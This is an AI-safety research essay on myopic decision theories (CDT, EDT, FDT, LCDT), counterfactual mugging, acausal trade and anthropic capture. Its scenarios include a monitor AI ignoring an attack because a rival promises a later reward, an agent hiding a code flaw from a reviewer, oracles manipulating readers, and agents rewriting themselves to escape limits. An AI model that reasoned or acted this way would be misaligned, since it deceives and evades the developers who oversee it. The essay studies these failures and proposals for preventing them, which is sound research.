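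Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle about paying for a benefit one already knows one won't get. In the usual version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, but now paying would only lose the agent $100.

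Xu and Hubinger's version has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the current agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the previous episode's agent +10 and the current agent −1. An agent that finds itself existing could press STOP and get +1, but its past self may have decided whether to let it exist by working out which button it would press, and would have preferred a successor that presses DEFERENCE.

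UDT and FDT agents pay in both versions, because they choose the policy that does best across all the cases in which someone predicts them. A CDT agent that knows how the coin landed refuses to pay the predictor, because paying only causes it a loss. An EDT agent that has updated on the coin also refuses, because paying is no longer evidence of a better outcome.

The two buttons also give an agent a more ordinary reason to defer. An agent that defers loses 1, but if its successor defers too, it gets 10 and ends up 9 ahead. STOP gives it only 1 and ends the environment, so no successor can reward it. A CDT agent that expects its successor to defer will therefore defer as well, and an EDT agent may treat its own deferring as evidence that a similar successor will do the same. An agent that already knows it exists and expects nothing from a successor only loses by deferring, just as it would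 by paying the predictor.

In the timestep-1000 and swapping examples, the agent doesn't know some fact, and learning it could end the cooperation. A UDT agent pays the mugger even though it knows how the coin landed, so more information wouldn't stop it from paying, though a different decision theory would.

Xu and Hubinger also have their agent wonder whether its past self is currently simulating it. This gives a CDT agent another possible reason to defer, because a simulated agent that presses DEFERENCE causes its past self to let the real one exist. This reason applies only if the simulated agent cares about the real one. The past self might instead predict the choice by reasoning, without running a simulation. Xu and Hubinger conclude that counterfactual muggings could occur quite widely.

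An agent that reasons this way could undo a correction to its goal. If developers remove a bad goal late in training and deploy the result, the deployed agent might still serve the old goal where doing so barely interferes with its new one, because it thinks it would have been less likely to exist if it were the kind of agent that ignored its earlier versions' values.

### When CDT endorses the best policy

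A CDT agent that may be in a simulation can also take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Even a 0.1% chance of being the simulation would be just enough.

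Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this generalises. They start from the policy that would have been best to commit to in advance by EDT's standard, which counts what the policy reveals about others. They then look for beliefs about its own location that would let a CDT agent endorse that policy.

Those beliefs are controversial even in simple cases. For example, a predictor might toss a coin. On heads, they fill the opaque box at random. On tails, they simulate the agent and fill the box if the simulation takes one box. The predictor is then right 75% of the time, and the agent chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a subject once or twice depending on a coin toss, and she can't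 remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at 1/2, which gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" give equal weight to each expected instance of the agent, which makes the chance 1/3. Either probability is high enough to justify taking one box, but the difference can matter a great deal in other cases.

In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein proved a general result for problems in which an agent interacts only with exact copies of itself. The result applies to a CDT agent that uses generalised thirding, in which the probability of being in a position is proportional to the expected number of times the agent occupies it. Whatever policy was best in advance, if the agent expects to follow it everywhere, it would gain nothing, by CDT's standard, from acting differently in its current position.

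Cooper and colleagues extend this to other people and machines whose behaviour merely depends on the agent's. If the agent cooperates with probability *p*, the other party cooperates with some probability *F*(*p*). What they can prove depends on the shape of *F*:

- If *F* is a polynomial that one can write with only non-negative coefficients, the other party behaves exactly as if it ran a fixed number of simulations of the agent and acted on the results. The 1997 proof then carries over.
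- If *F* is only continuous, models with more and more simulations approximate it, and some sequence of policies that CDT endorses in those models approaches the best ones.
- If *F* is differentiable, so that it has a definite slope everywhere, a broader rule gives the result directly and needs no simulations. The rule weights each position by how strongly the behaviour there responds to the agent's policy.

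The original button problem fits the polynomial case. If an agent and its predecessor make the same choice with probability *q* (at least one half), the agent can think of the predecessor as simulating it with probability 2*q* − 1 and otherwise tossing a coin. The expected number of simulations per real agent is then 2*q* − 1. If the agent is real, pressing gains it 1. If it is the simulation, pressing makes the real agent lose 10. A CDT agent that uses thirding therefore refrains when 10 × (2*q* − 1) is greater than 1, which means when *q* is above 0.55, the same threshold as for an EDT agent. For a CDT agent that uses halfing, the threshold is about 0.59.

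A developer who chose CDT to keep an agent focused on its episode could therefore get the same behaviour as with EDT if the agent had unusual beliefs about where it was, though this also depends on the agent's goal. In Cooper and colleagues' model, every instance shares one utility function, so a simulated agent wants the real one to do well. A simulated agent that cared only about reward inside the simulation would press the button. Time-limited myopia can describe either agent, but the argument fails for the second.

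CDT can also endorse much worse policies. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That would make six simulations for each real Dorothea, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated.

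CDT then endorses three policies: always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The last is the best in advance, with an expected payoff of about 2.19. Always defecting yields 2.08, and cooperating 36% of the time yields about 1.68, the lowest of any possible policy. With these beliefs, CDT endorses exactly those policies at which the payoff expected in advance has no upward slope towards any action. This includes the worst policy because the slope is zero at the bottom of a smooth curve as well as at the top.

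The proofs also assume that the other party's random choices are independent of each other and that *F* has no jumps. A predictor who filled the box only for agents certain to take one box would violate the second assumption. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-location makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

These results concern what a CDT agent could consistently do, but a trained model may have no settled view about which episode it is in. The early-2026 post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that every major language model one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, smokes in the smoking lesion problem and gives the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty. Cooper and colleagues' argument depends on thirding, but a model's answer to a famous puzzle is weak evidence that it would reason the same way about its own situation.

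### Payment from whoever holds power later

Other people and AI systems could also deliberately make an agent uncertain about its place in a series or in a predictor's calculations. Mallen considers this in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (Redwood Research, February 2026). Developers have fairly tight control over local incentives, the reward they give in training and deployment, but they can't stop others from offering distant ones. A competing nation, for example, could promise to reward an AI later for helping that nation now. An AI that wanted only reward might then undermine its developers, hide its bad tendencies, or let through an attack it was supposed to watch for.

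The simplest method is to reward the AI later. Someone who gains control of the AI's records and training could look up what it did in this episode and assign the episode a high reward. The AI's action would cause this reward, so an AI that follows CDT has a reason to do what that person wants, even without copies or correlations. Redwood Research's later post on fitness-seekers (AIs whose goal is something like reward) gives the example of an AI that monitors another AI. The monitor would normally report an attack to earn its reward, but it may stay silent if it expects the other AI to take over and then reward those who helped.

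Someone could instead simulate the AI in a situation that looks like its real one and reward the simulated copies, but not the original, for doing what the simulator wants. An AI that can't tell whether it is the original might comply, since doing so would cause it to receive a reward if it is a copy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this anthropic capture. An AI that gives enough weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation acts to please whoever might be running it, even if no such simulation exists.

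What the AI does could depend on whether it is a halfer or a thirder. For example, a monitor might give a 1% chance to a rival someday running 1,000 simulations of the monitor's present situation. A thirder counts ten expected copies for each original and concludes that it is in a simulation with probability 10/11, or about 91%. A halfer puts the probability at about 1%. If the developers reward reporting an attack as much as the rival rewards ignoring it, the thirder ignores the attack and the halfer reports it. A thirder is therefore vulnerable to simulators that are unlikely to exist but would run very many copies.

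Acausal trade differs from both methods because what the AI does has no effect on what it receives, so a CDT agent that knew its own position would refuse. A later reward can still involve acausal reasoning by whoever gives it, since someone already in power is like Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching town. The AI itself only needs to expect the reward, which a CDT agent can do.

### Reasons to doubt that a model would respond

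Mallen calls influence by adversaries who never communicate with the AI "plausible (though quite uncertain)". The main argument for it is that whoever ends up in power could reward the AI with a minute share of their resources, by raising a number in a computer's memory or running some copies. People have rarely made material payments to those who helped earlier generations, but such payments usually take much more.

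The AI would have to do some difficult reasoning. According to *Secret loyalties likely raise remote-influenceability*, a post about AIs covertly trained to serve an outside party, an AI that responds to distant incentives would plausibly have to understand its situation very well, work out that an outside party could control its reward, infer what that party wants, weigh the distant reward against the immediate one, and act without its developers noticing. If it can't tell which of several rivals will win, or the rivals want opposite things, much of the incentive may cancel out.

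The same post lists caring about reward beyond the current episode among the requirements, which seems too strong. An AI could care only about the reward for this episode and still count a reward that someone assigns to the episode years later. It would be indifferent to that later reward if its goal were also myopic in calendar time, and Mallen thinks many fitness-seeking goals would be, because rewards in training always came soon after actions. A simulated reward would arrive within what the AI experiences as its current episode, so even an AI that was myopic in both senses could respond to it.

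Whether an AI counts a copy's reward as its own also depends on what it identifies with. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (March 2026) suggests that a model may at first identify with every instance that shares its parameters, since its training text refers to AIs by model name. But the post also describes a model's idea of itself as easy to change, and mentions that Claude 4.6 Opus has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, as if it were only that instance. A model that identifies with all its copies could want the simulated ones to get their reward even if it were certain it was the original.

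Developers also run the AI many times, which is another reason for doubt. A situation that looks like a chance to help a rival could easily be a training episode or a test, and the AI has much better evidence for these than for any future simulator. In the earlier example, if the monitor also expected its developers to run 1,000 tests that looked the same, a thirder would count 1,001 instances in which reporting the attack earns the reward and 10 in which ignoring it does. It would therefore report the attack.

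Training also shaped the AI's thinking through local rewards alone, so it would tend to remove any habit of giving up immediate reward for distant reward. But Mallen thinks distant incentives will probably not conflict with immediate ones, and may take effect when the immediate ones are relatively weak. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly expects training to favour indifference to anthropic capture only weakly, if at all, because the simulator's incentives would mostly agree with the trainer's. Good behaviour throughout training would then be little evidence of what the AI would do when its choice hardly affected its own reward but mattered a great deal to an outsider.

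That is most likely in high-stakes situations, such as when the AI is guarding against an attack, because many parties would want to influence it then. Redwood Research's proposals include checking the AI's written reasoning for signs that it is considering other people's incentives, and giving it rewards that are easy to provide so that it prefers the developers to stay in control. Another is to train copies of the AI in identical-looking situations with reward functions designed by different people, and to deploy only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. Mallen also considers persuading the AI that its developers are more likely to stay in power than they really are. That false belief could make the AI's strategic advice worse, so he would use this approach mainly on AIs that monitor others.

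## What a myopic decision theory must refuse, and where CDT falls short

An agent that cares only about its current episode can still give up reward to benefit other episodes, because it reasons about similar agents, predictors or simulations. *Open Problems with Myopia* attributes most of these failures to the agent being "too smart". Xu and Hubinger therefore suggest limiting how the agent reasons as well as what it values. They call the result a dumb decision theory (DDT) and set five requirements for an agent that uses one. The last column of the table gives their assessment of CDT.

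| A DDT agent should | Route to other episodes that this closes | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defect against copies of itself, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Refraining because similar agents will refrain too | Meets it |
| 2. Cheat on acausal deals | Bargains between agents that predict each other | Meets it |
| 3. Never reason from anthropic uncertainty | Acting for every episode, copy or simulation it might be in | Might meet it |
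| 4. Refuse counterfactual muggings | Serving an earlier version of itself that decided whether it would exist | Meets it |
| 5. Never become or build an agent that isn't DDT | Reopening the other routes through a changed self or a successor | Fails it |

Under the second requirement, a DDT agent must do more than refuse deals. It pretends to be the kind of agent that keeps them, then tries to break them, and it can't commit itself in advance. This cheating is desirable in a safe agent because a partner that predicts it offers nothing, and a partner that doesn't predict it gets nothing back.

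For the fourth, Xu and Hubinger refer to a card game. A player draws a high or low card at random and may show it to an opponent. The opponent then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and the player loses *p*² dollars. A player with a low card can reduce the loss to zero by showing it, and a DDT agent always does. An opponent who knows this is certain that any hidden card is high, so the agent loses $1 on every high card, or 50 cents a game on average. A player known never to show a card would lose only 25 cents a game, but when it drew a low card, it would have to accept a loss it could avoid in order to lose less if it had drawn a high one.

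CDT's uncertain result on the third requirement matters more than the table suggests because it also affects the first and fourth. A CDT agent that thinks it may be the predictor's simulation can take one box in Newcomb's problem, which breaks the first requirement, and it can pay a counterfactual mugger for a similar reason. CDT reliably meets those two requirements only if the agent is sure whether it is the simulation.

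The list also doesn't specify the agent's goal. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent's goal in each episode could be not to press the button, and that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. An agent might also aim to do well by the algorithm that trains it, which would make it myopic, well behaved in training and unsafe. They consider this unlikely because such a goal is more complicated than most training objectives and they see no series of small improvements that would lead to it.

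### What each theory treats as under the agent's control

CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about which parts of the world vary with the agent's choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows this by giving every variable in a causal graph a second node, which represents the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. For a decision *D*, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, written *D̃*.

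In Newcomb's problem, the rule affects the payoff *U* in two ways. It determines the decision, and it also affects the prediction, because the predictor's method depends on the rule. The three theories calculate expected utility as follows, where *Obs* is whatever the agent has observed:

EDT: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, *Obs*]

CDT: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *Obs*]

FDT: E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)]

An EDT agent treats its decision as evidence about its decision rule, and therefore about the prediction. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision in its causal graph, and an FDT agent reasons as if it sets the rule itself.

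The last two formulas differ in the variable the agent sets, but FDT also drops the observations, which makes it updateless, and uses a different notion of cause. Suppose twins run the same source code. In the physical sense of cause that CDT uses, the code is a common cause of both twins' rules, so changing one twin's rule does not change the other's. In FDT's logical sense, an agent that sets its rule changes what the code produces wherever it runs, so the other twin's rule changes too.

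MacDermott and colleagues separate these two features and get six theories. One is an updateless CDT, in which the agent sets its rule but counts only physical effects. This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and defects against its twin, so it meets half of the first requirement. Ordinary CDT is the only one of the six under which the agent both takes two boxes and defects. To meet the first requirement, an agent must treat its present act as the only thing it controls, and must not treat that act as evidence about anything upstream of it.

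### Why a CDT agent would change itself

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a predictor will read its code and fill the boxes on Tuesday, and that the agent will choose between them on Wednesday. The agent can work out that it will take both boxes, and that the predictor will foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. But on Monday it can still rewrite its code, which would cause the predictor to read a different decision rule and so change what goes into the box. When the agent evaluates the rewrite as an intervention, it cuts only the arrows leading into Monday's act, so the path from the new rule to the prediction stays intact. CDT therefore recommends that the agent rewrite itself to take only the opaque box.

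MacDermott and colleagues calculate the gain from commitment in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. An agent that will take both boxes expects $11,000. One that has committed to leaving the $1,000 whenever it sees the million expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that can't rewrite its own code can get the same benefit by building a successor that takes one box and letting the successor choose.

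CDT isn't the only theory with this weakness. Casper (2020) notes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that an EDT agent about to face the smoking lesion problem would rewrite itself to use CDT. Casper argues that if a decision theory is useful at all, an agent will discover the theory's flaws by using it to decide whether to keep it.

But the argument doesn't show that a time-limited CDT agent would start cooperating across episodes. In the button problem, the agent's predecessor has already acted and won't respond to any change in the agent's code. Its successor might respond, but only after the agent's own episode is over, so the agent would gain nothing by rewriting itself.

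Deals within a single episode are more of a problem. Suppose that, early in an episode, an agent can rewrite itself at a cost of 1. A partner will then inspect its code and give it 10 points if it will later return a favour that costs 2. An unmodified CDT agent would keep the 10 points and refuse to return the favour, so the partner gives it nothing. By rewriting itself, it gets 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, all within the episode. It could adopt a narrow rule that covers only this partner, and it would then still press the button in later episodes. It could also switch to FDT entirely, in which case it would refrain. The agent has no reason to prefer the narrow rule, since it doesn't care what its modified self does after the episode. Much then depends on which change is easier to make and on whether the developers keep modifications that an agent makes to itself. (LCDT's designers try to remove the incentive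 by having the agent assume that it can't affect any decision, including its own later ones.)

### Ordinary influence on other agents

CDT has a second gap, which the five requirements don't cover. A CDT agent considers all the causal effects of its actions, including effects on what other agents decide. If a later agent or a person can change its reward for the current episode, the CDT agent has a reason to influence them.

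Armstrong gives an example with oracles whose answers are each too short to do harm alone. The first oracle sends one piece of a harmful message, the second sees it and adds another, and so on, until the combined message gets people to create an AI that gives every oracle the maximum reward. If that AI arrives while all their episodes are still running, a CDT oracle has a reason to send its piece, even if it doesn't resemble the others or bargain with them. Armstrong's remedy is to have the oracles answer simultaneously, so that none can respond to another's answer.

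An agent that accepts acausal deals can also draw a CDT agent into one. Armstrong shows this with counterfactual oracles, which earn reward only when a random event erases their answer before anyone reads it. Developers then score the answer against what actually happened. This design is meant to remove any reason to manipulate the reader, since an oracle earns nothing when someone reads its answer. But suppose two such oracles each have a 1% chance of erasure, and both give manipulative answers. If only one answer is erased, people read the other and create an AI that makes the erased answer score perfectly. If both answers are erased, honest answers score best.

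Now suppose the second oracle uses FDT and visibly commits to the manipulative answer. The first oracle uses CDT and earns reward only if its own answer is erased. When that happens, people read the second oracle's answer 99 times out of 100, so the first oracle does much better by being manipulative too. Armstrong accepts that two CDT oracles would not trade with each other, but here the first oracle treats the second one's commitment as a fact and chooses the best response.

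### Making an agent ignore deals

In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong described how oracles could cooperate. Ten days later he proposed a remedy, which Xu and Hubinger cite as a possible way to meet the second requirement. The agent first uses FDT to predict how everyone else would act if it gave some harmless default answer. It then holds their actions fixed and uses causal reasoning to pick its own best response. In the example, the second oracle has no reason to be manipulative if it expects the first to give the default answer, so the first assumes that the second will be honest and is honest too.

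This works only if the first oracle sees through the second one's commitment. An oracle that appeared certain to be manipulative whatever happened could still draw it into a trade, and so could one whose designer made it manipulative for that purpose. The two-step agent also acts on a false picture of the world, because it responds to what others would do if it gave the default answer, even if it gives a different one. Armstrong says the design isn't stable, because the agent defects against its own copies and would try to build a successor that reasons differently. It therefore fails the fifth requirement, as CDT does.

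An earlier proposal changes the agent's goal but not its decision theory. In *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), Armstrong imagines Clippy, which values paperclips, and Stapley, which values staples. They can't affect each other but reason identically. Each can make one item that it values or ten that the other values. If they help each other, each gets ten of the items it values, so they cooperate.

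Armstrong then supposes that Clippy starts up only if some almost certain event *X* occurs, and replaces its utility *p* with

*p*′ = *p* − E(*p* | not *X*)

The subtracted term is the number of paperclips there would be if Clippy had never started up. If both agents cooperate, Stapley makes ten paperclips whether or not Clippy exists, so *p*′ is about 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that wouldn't otherwise exist, so *p*′ is 1 − 0 = 1. Clippy therefore defects, and a matching change to Stapley's utility makes Stapley defect too.

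The same subtraction works in the button problem. Suppose the agent's choice is perfectly correlated with its predecessor's, and an episode receives its −10 penalty even if its agent never starts up. Pressing is then worth (1 − 10) − (−10) = 1 and refraining is worth 0, so even an EDT agent presses. A reader asked whether the barrier simply makes an agent behave as if it used CDT. One reply was that CDT isn't stable, but developers could combine the barrier with a decision theory that is. This is an advantage because an agent that already uses a stable theory has no reason to replace it.

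But the barrier fails if the other agent can check whether Clippy exists. If Stapley made paperclips only after confirming that Clippy had started up, the subtracted term would be 0 and cooperation would be worth 10 again. An earlier episode's agent can't check whether its successor will start up, so this weakness matters more for trade between separate systems. Another commenter worried that an agent that values only its own contribution might use its own subagents to replace other agents that were already producing what it wants, so that the output counted as its own.

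### Planning with one model of the world

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses physical isolation to deal with ordinary causal influence. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and types in rewards. It maximises only the reward for the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, with zero reward for any remaining steps. By the time the agent can affect anything outside the room, its rewards have already been given, so it gains nothing from power there.

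The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), discusses a loophole in which the agent might find a way to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter its past rewards, which are stored in computer memory. To address this, Cohen and colleagues give a lower prior probability to world models that need a lot of memory during an episode. This favours models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens, and an agent using such a model has no reason to try to change the outside world. The safety result depends on a further assumption about these models and holds only in the limit of many episodes. Building the agent would also take far too much computation, since it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

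Neither the room nor the prior was designed to stop acausal reasoning. Xu and Hubinger mention the agent because it plans with only its most probable model of the world, which gives no protection if that model is a simulation. Someone replying to the commenter who raised this objection conceded that the method doesn't help much, but suggested that uncertainty itself might be undesirable in an agent.

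The agent also plans from a complete record of earlier episodes, so it would press the button, like an EDT agent that has seen what its predecessor did. But the record doesn't cover agents outside the agent's own training run.

### Deliberate weaknesses

A DDT agent would be predictably bad at certain unusual decisions and competent at everything else. Casper calls such a weakness an Achilles heel. He requires that developers be able to implant it and that it last, cause failures in niche situations and do little harm in ordinary ones. CDT is one of the nine Achilles heels he surveys.

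One of his examples shows how a CDT agent can lose money. A predictor offers the agent two boxes. It has put −$1 in the box it expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other. The contents always total $2, so whatever the agent believes about the prediction, at least one box has an expected value of $1 or more. A CDT agent therefore plays, loses $1 to an accurate predictor, and is willing to play again. Anyone able to predict the agent could exploit it, and the agent would have one more reason to rewrite itself.

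Casper acknowledges that most of these weaknesses would not last by default. A system that knows about a weakness may find a way around it, and a system that builds successors need not pass it on. He also doubts that getting an AI to make bad bets is a very useful way to contain it, since developers could often get the same behaviour by offering it reward.

Another of his candidates conflicts with the third requirement. If an AI believed it was in a simulation whose operators would shut it down for misbehaving, it would have a reason to behave well. Casper suggests developers could encourage this belief, for instance by telling the AI that they had simulated its precursors before running them for real. But an AI that takes this possibility seriously may also try to please whoever else might be simulating it, including distant simulators that its developers want it to ignore.

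### Whether a capable system could stay this way

A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* called DDT perhaps the best option available, but felt "a sense of doom" about human control depending on it. The commenter's concern was that AI systems would become more capable than people in many important ways, while people stayed in control by keeping them dull in a few others. The commenter compared this to wrestling a crocodile by holding its mouth shut, which works because the muscles that open its jaws are much weaker than those that close them.

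The reply was that a DDT agent needn't be stupid in any deep sense, just a different sort of agent, which might see agents that trade acausally as giving up utility for nothing. This is a fair point about the word "dumb", since many philosophers defend CDT as the rational theory. But it doesn't answer the practical worry, and the reply included the concession that UDT agents would do better in the decision problems that agents in our universe face. A capable agent could notice this, and where a change would benefit it within its own episode, it would have the incentive described above to rewrite itself.

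Xu and Hubinger's third requirement, that a DDT agent always think it knows who it is, drew a more specific objection. An agent could meet this requirement while being certain that it is in a simulation. According to the comment, the agent would have to believe that humans created it on a planet where life arose naturally, and that no other intelligence had arranged for those humans to exist. The commenter doubted that developers could shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, at least at the time, and expected making an agent DDT to be about as hard as aligning it. If that is right, DDT loses most of its appeal, since its purpose was to provide safety before anyone knew how to give an AI the right goals.

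Armstrong suggests two ways to avoid relying on the belief. One is to tell an oracle which box it is in and which question it is answering, and have it behave as if this were true even if it isn't. A commenter objected that a distant simulator could give its copies the same instruction while rewarding them for something else. The other is to define the agent's goal so that it counts only what happens in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics and lasts for trillions of years. An agent with that goal could think it was probably in a small simulation and still ignore the simulator, because nothing that happened there would count. Armstrong accepts that the agent would perform badly if it really were in a simulation. Developers would also have to instil a very precise goal, which may be no easier than instilling a precise belief.

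## How LCDT makes a decision

Xu and Hubinger's requirements for a dumb decision theory describe how an agent should respond to famous puzzles such as Newcomb's problem. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Shimi and Hubinger started from the same approach but found that the puzzles didn't show clearly how much ability an agent would lose by becoming less deceptive. So they wrote a set of small decision problems, some of which a useful agent should solve and some of which reward deception, and looked for a theory that handled both.

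They also doubted that a time limit would be enough. An agent that can plan only a very short way ahead can't do much, but one that can plan further may have time to deceive someone within the limit, and nobody knows where to set that limit. An LCDT agent has no time limit, but it decides as if its action had no effect on any other decision, including its own later ones. One reader objected that this was hardly myopia, since the agent still plans for the future. The reply suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia", which the reader thought only slightly better.

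### The procedure

The agent starts with a causal graph of its situation, in which a label marks every node that is some agent's decision. It then does the following:

1. It finds every path along the arrows from its own act to another decision node, including its own later decisions.
2. It cuts the last arrow in each of these paths, which is the one pointing into the other decision.
3. It gives each of those decisions a fixed probability distribution. To do this, it takes a prior over its own act (the probabilities it assigns in advance to the things it might do) and averages over what the other decision would be in each case.
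4. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility in the altered graph, as a CDT agent would.

Suppose an LCDT agent writes a message, and a person reads it and decides whether to open a door. In its causal model, the agent cuts the arrow from the message to the person's decision. It still expects its action to change the message, but it plans as if the person would do the same thing whatever the message said. If the message also took up disk space, the agent would account for that effect, because the path to it doesn't go through anyone's decision.

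The agent cuts nothing if no causal path leads from its action to the other decision. In a penalty kick, for example, the goalkeeper often has to dive before seeing where the ball is going, so an LCDT agent taking the kick would predict the dive and respond to it as a CDT agent would.

The difference from CDT is easiest to write for a graph with one other decision. Let *d* be the agent's act, *a* the other agent's decision and *U*(*d*, *a*) the resulting utility. The agent's prior over its own act is π. The expected utility of *d* is then:

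CDT: Σ P(*a* | do(*d*)) · *U*(*d*, *a*)

LCDT: Σ P*(*a*) · *U*(*d*, *a*), where P*(*a*) = Σ π(*d*′) · P(*a* | do(*d*′))

The first two sums run over the other agent's possible decisions, and the last runs over the acts *d*′ the agent might choose. P(*a*) doesn't contain *d*, so the agent makes the same forecast of the other decision for every act it considers. In a larger graph, the agent makes this replacement for every decision downstream of its act. Each of those decisions can still depend on causes that the agent's act doesn't affect.

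### A graph with three nodes

Suppose an AI system has written a flawed program and can either hide the flaw or leave it visible. A reviewer then approves or rejects the program. The graph has nodes for the AI's act, the reviewer's decision and the AI's utility. Arrows run from the act to the other two nodes and from the reviewer's decision to the utility.

Approval is worth 10 to the AI, and the effort of hiding the flaw subtracts 1. The reviewer approves with probability 0.9 if the flaw is hidden and 0.2 if it is visible.

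| | Hide the flaw | Leave it visible |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| LCDT, prior of 50% on hiding | 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5 | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 |
| LCDT, prior of 90% on hiding | 0.83 × 10 − 1 = 7.3 | 0.83 × 10 = 8.3 |

The CDT agent hides the flaw. The LCDT agent cuts the arrow into the reviewer's decision, so it calculates that hiding the flaw would only lower its payoff, and it leaves the flaw visible. Its prior changes the payoff it expects, but leaving the flaw visible is better by exactly 1 in both rows.

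If hiding the flaw took no effort, the LCDT agent would be indifferent between hiding and revealing it. A commenter on Shimi and Hubinger's post noted that such an agent wouldn't spend effort on concealment but wouldn't necessarily reveal anything either. The commenter thought this was acceptable because active efforts to deceive are the main worry.

The LCDT agent can know how reviewers behave, because it makes the cuts only when it decides. Between decisions, it can learn from an accurate model in which its acts do influence people. In the comments, Koen Holtman, who had developed similar designs, compared this to using two models. The agent starts with a reasonably accurate model of the world, alters a copy, finds the best act in that copy and performs it in the real world. Another reader thought that an agent able to build a causal model would notice the missing links. Hubinger replied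 that it should know the links exist but not care about them when choosing.

### When the prior matters

According to Shimi and Hubinger, the prior can affect an LCDT agent's choice only if the agent's act reaches some later node by a path with no other decision on it, and another decision downstream of the act affects the same node. The reviewer example meets both conditions, since the AI's effort and the reviewer's verdict both affect the AI's utility. But the prior still made no difference to the choice, because the two effects simply add up. For the prior to matter, the value of the agent's act must also depend on what the other decision turns out to be.

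Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that could start building a paperclip factory. Suppose starting costs 1, and the factory is worth 5 if the agent later decides to finish it and nothing otherwise. The agent assumes it can't influence its later decision, so it uses a fixed probability *k* that it will finish. Starting is then worth 5*k* − 1, and the agent starts if *k* is above 1/5.

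One reader argued that the agent's prior about its own future actions creates a dilemma. If the agent expects never to act again, it won't begin any plan that takes more than one step, and it may not even stop to gather information. If it expects to go on making decisions much as it does now, it can plan for the long term again. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that they don't know how to compute the prior, but say that it doesn't affect the answers in their test problems.

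Holtman found the definition ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the prior may take events before the decision into account. He regarded this as a setting developers could adjust to give stronger protection against manipulation, though the agent would lose some of its ability to plan.

### The button problem

Shimi and Hubinger don't apply LCDT to the button problem, but their definition implies that the agent presses. Its reward depends on its own act (+1 for pressing) and its predecessor's (−10 if the predecessor pressed). The predecessor has already acted, so no path leads from the agent's act to the predecessor's decision. A path may lead to the successor's decision, and the agent would cut the last arrow in that path, but the successor can't affect this episode's reward.

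The agent therefore calculates exactly as a CDT agent does, and presses.

The agent ignores the correlation with its predecessor because CDT ignores it, and the extra cuts contribute nothing to this. An agent that made the same cuts but used EDT for the last step would still treat its own act as evidence about its predecessor's, and it would refrain whenever the probability that the two agents make the same choice was above 55%. The choice between CDT and EDT therefore matters a great deal for acausal cooperation, but Shimi and Hubinger say they chose CDT mainly because causal graphs are convenient to work with, and that one could argue EDT is as good a starting point.

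The cuts don't help with the second version of the button either, in which a press takes 10 from every agent after timestep 1000. The agent's press may lower its own reward directly, with no other decision in between. An LCDT agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past timestep 1000 won't press the button, and neither would a CDT agent.

### Choosing whether to self-modify

The extra cuts matter for the only requirement on Xu and Hubinger's list that CDT fails: an agent must never become or build an agent that isn't DDT.

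Suppose a partner inspects an agent's code and pays the agent 10 if it is going to return the favour, which costs the agent 2. A CDT agent gains by spending 1 to rewrite itself as an agent that keeps deals.

For an LCDT agent, the partner's decision to pay and the agent's own later decision to return the favour are both downstream of the rewrite. It cuts the arrows into both and uses fixed probabilities, *a* for the partner paying and *b* for the favour being returned. The options are then worth:

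Rewrite: 10*a* − 2*b* − 1

Don't rewrite: 10*a* − 2*b*

Whatever *a* and *b* are, the agent expects to lose 1 and gain nothing by rewriting itself, so it stays as it is. For the same reason, it wouldn't rewrite itself on Monday to impress a predictor who will read its code on Tuesday, provided that its graph marks the predictor as an agent.

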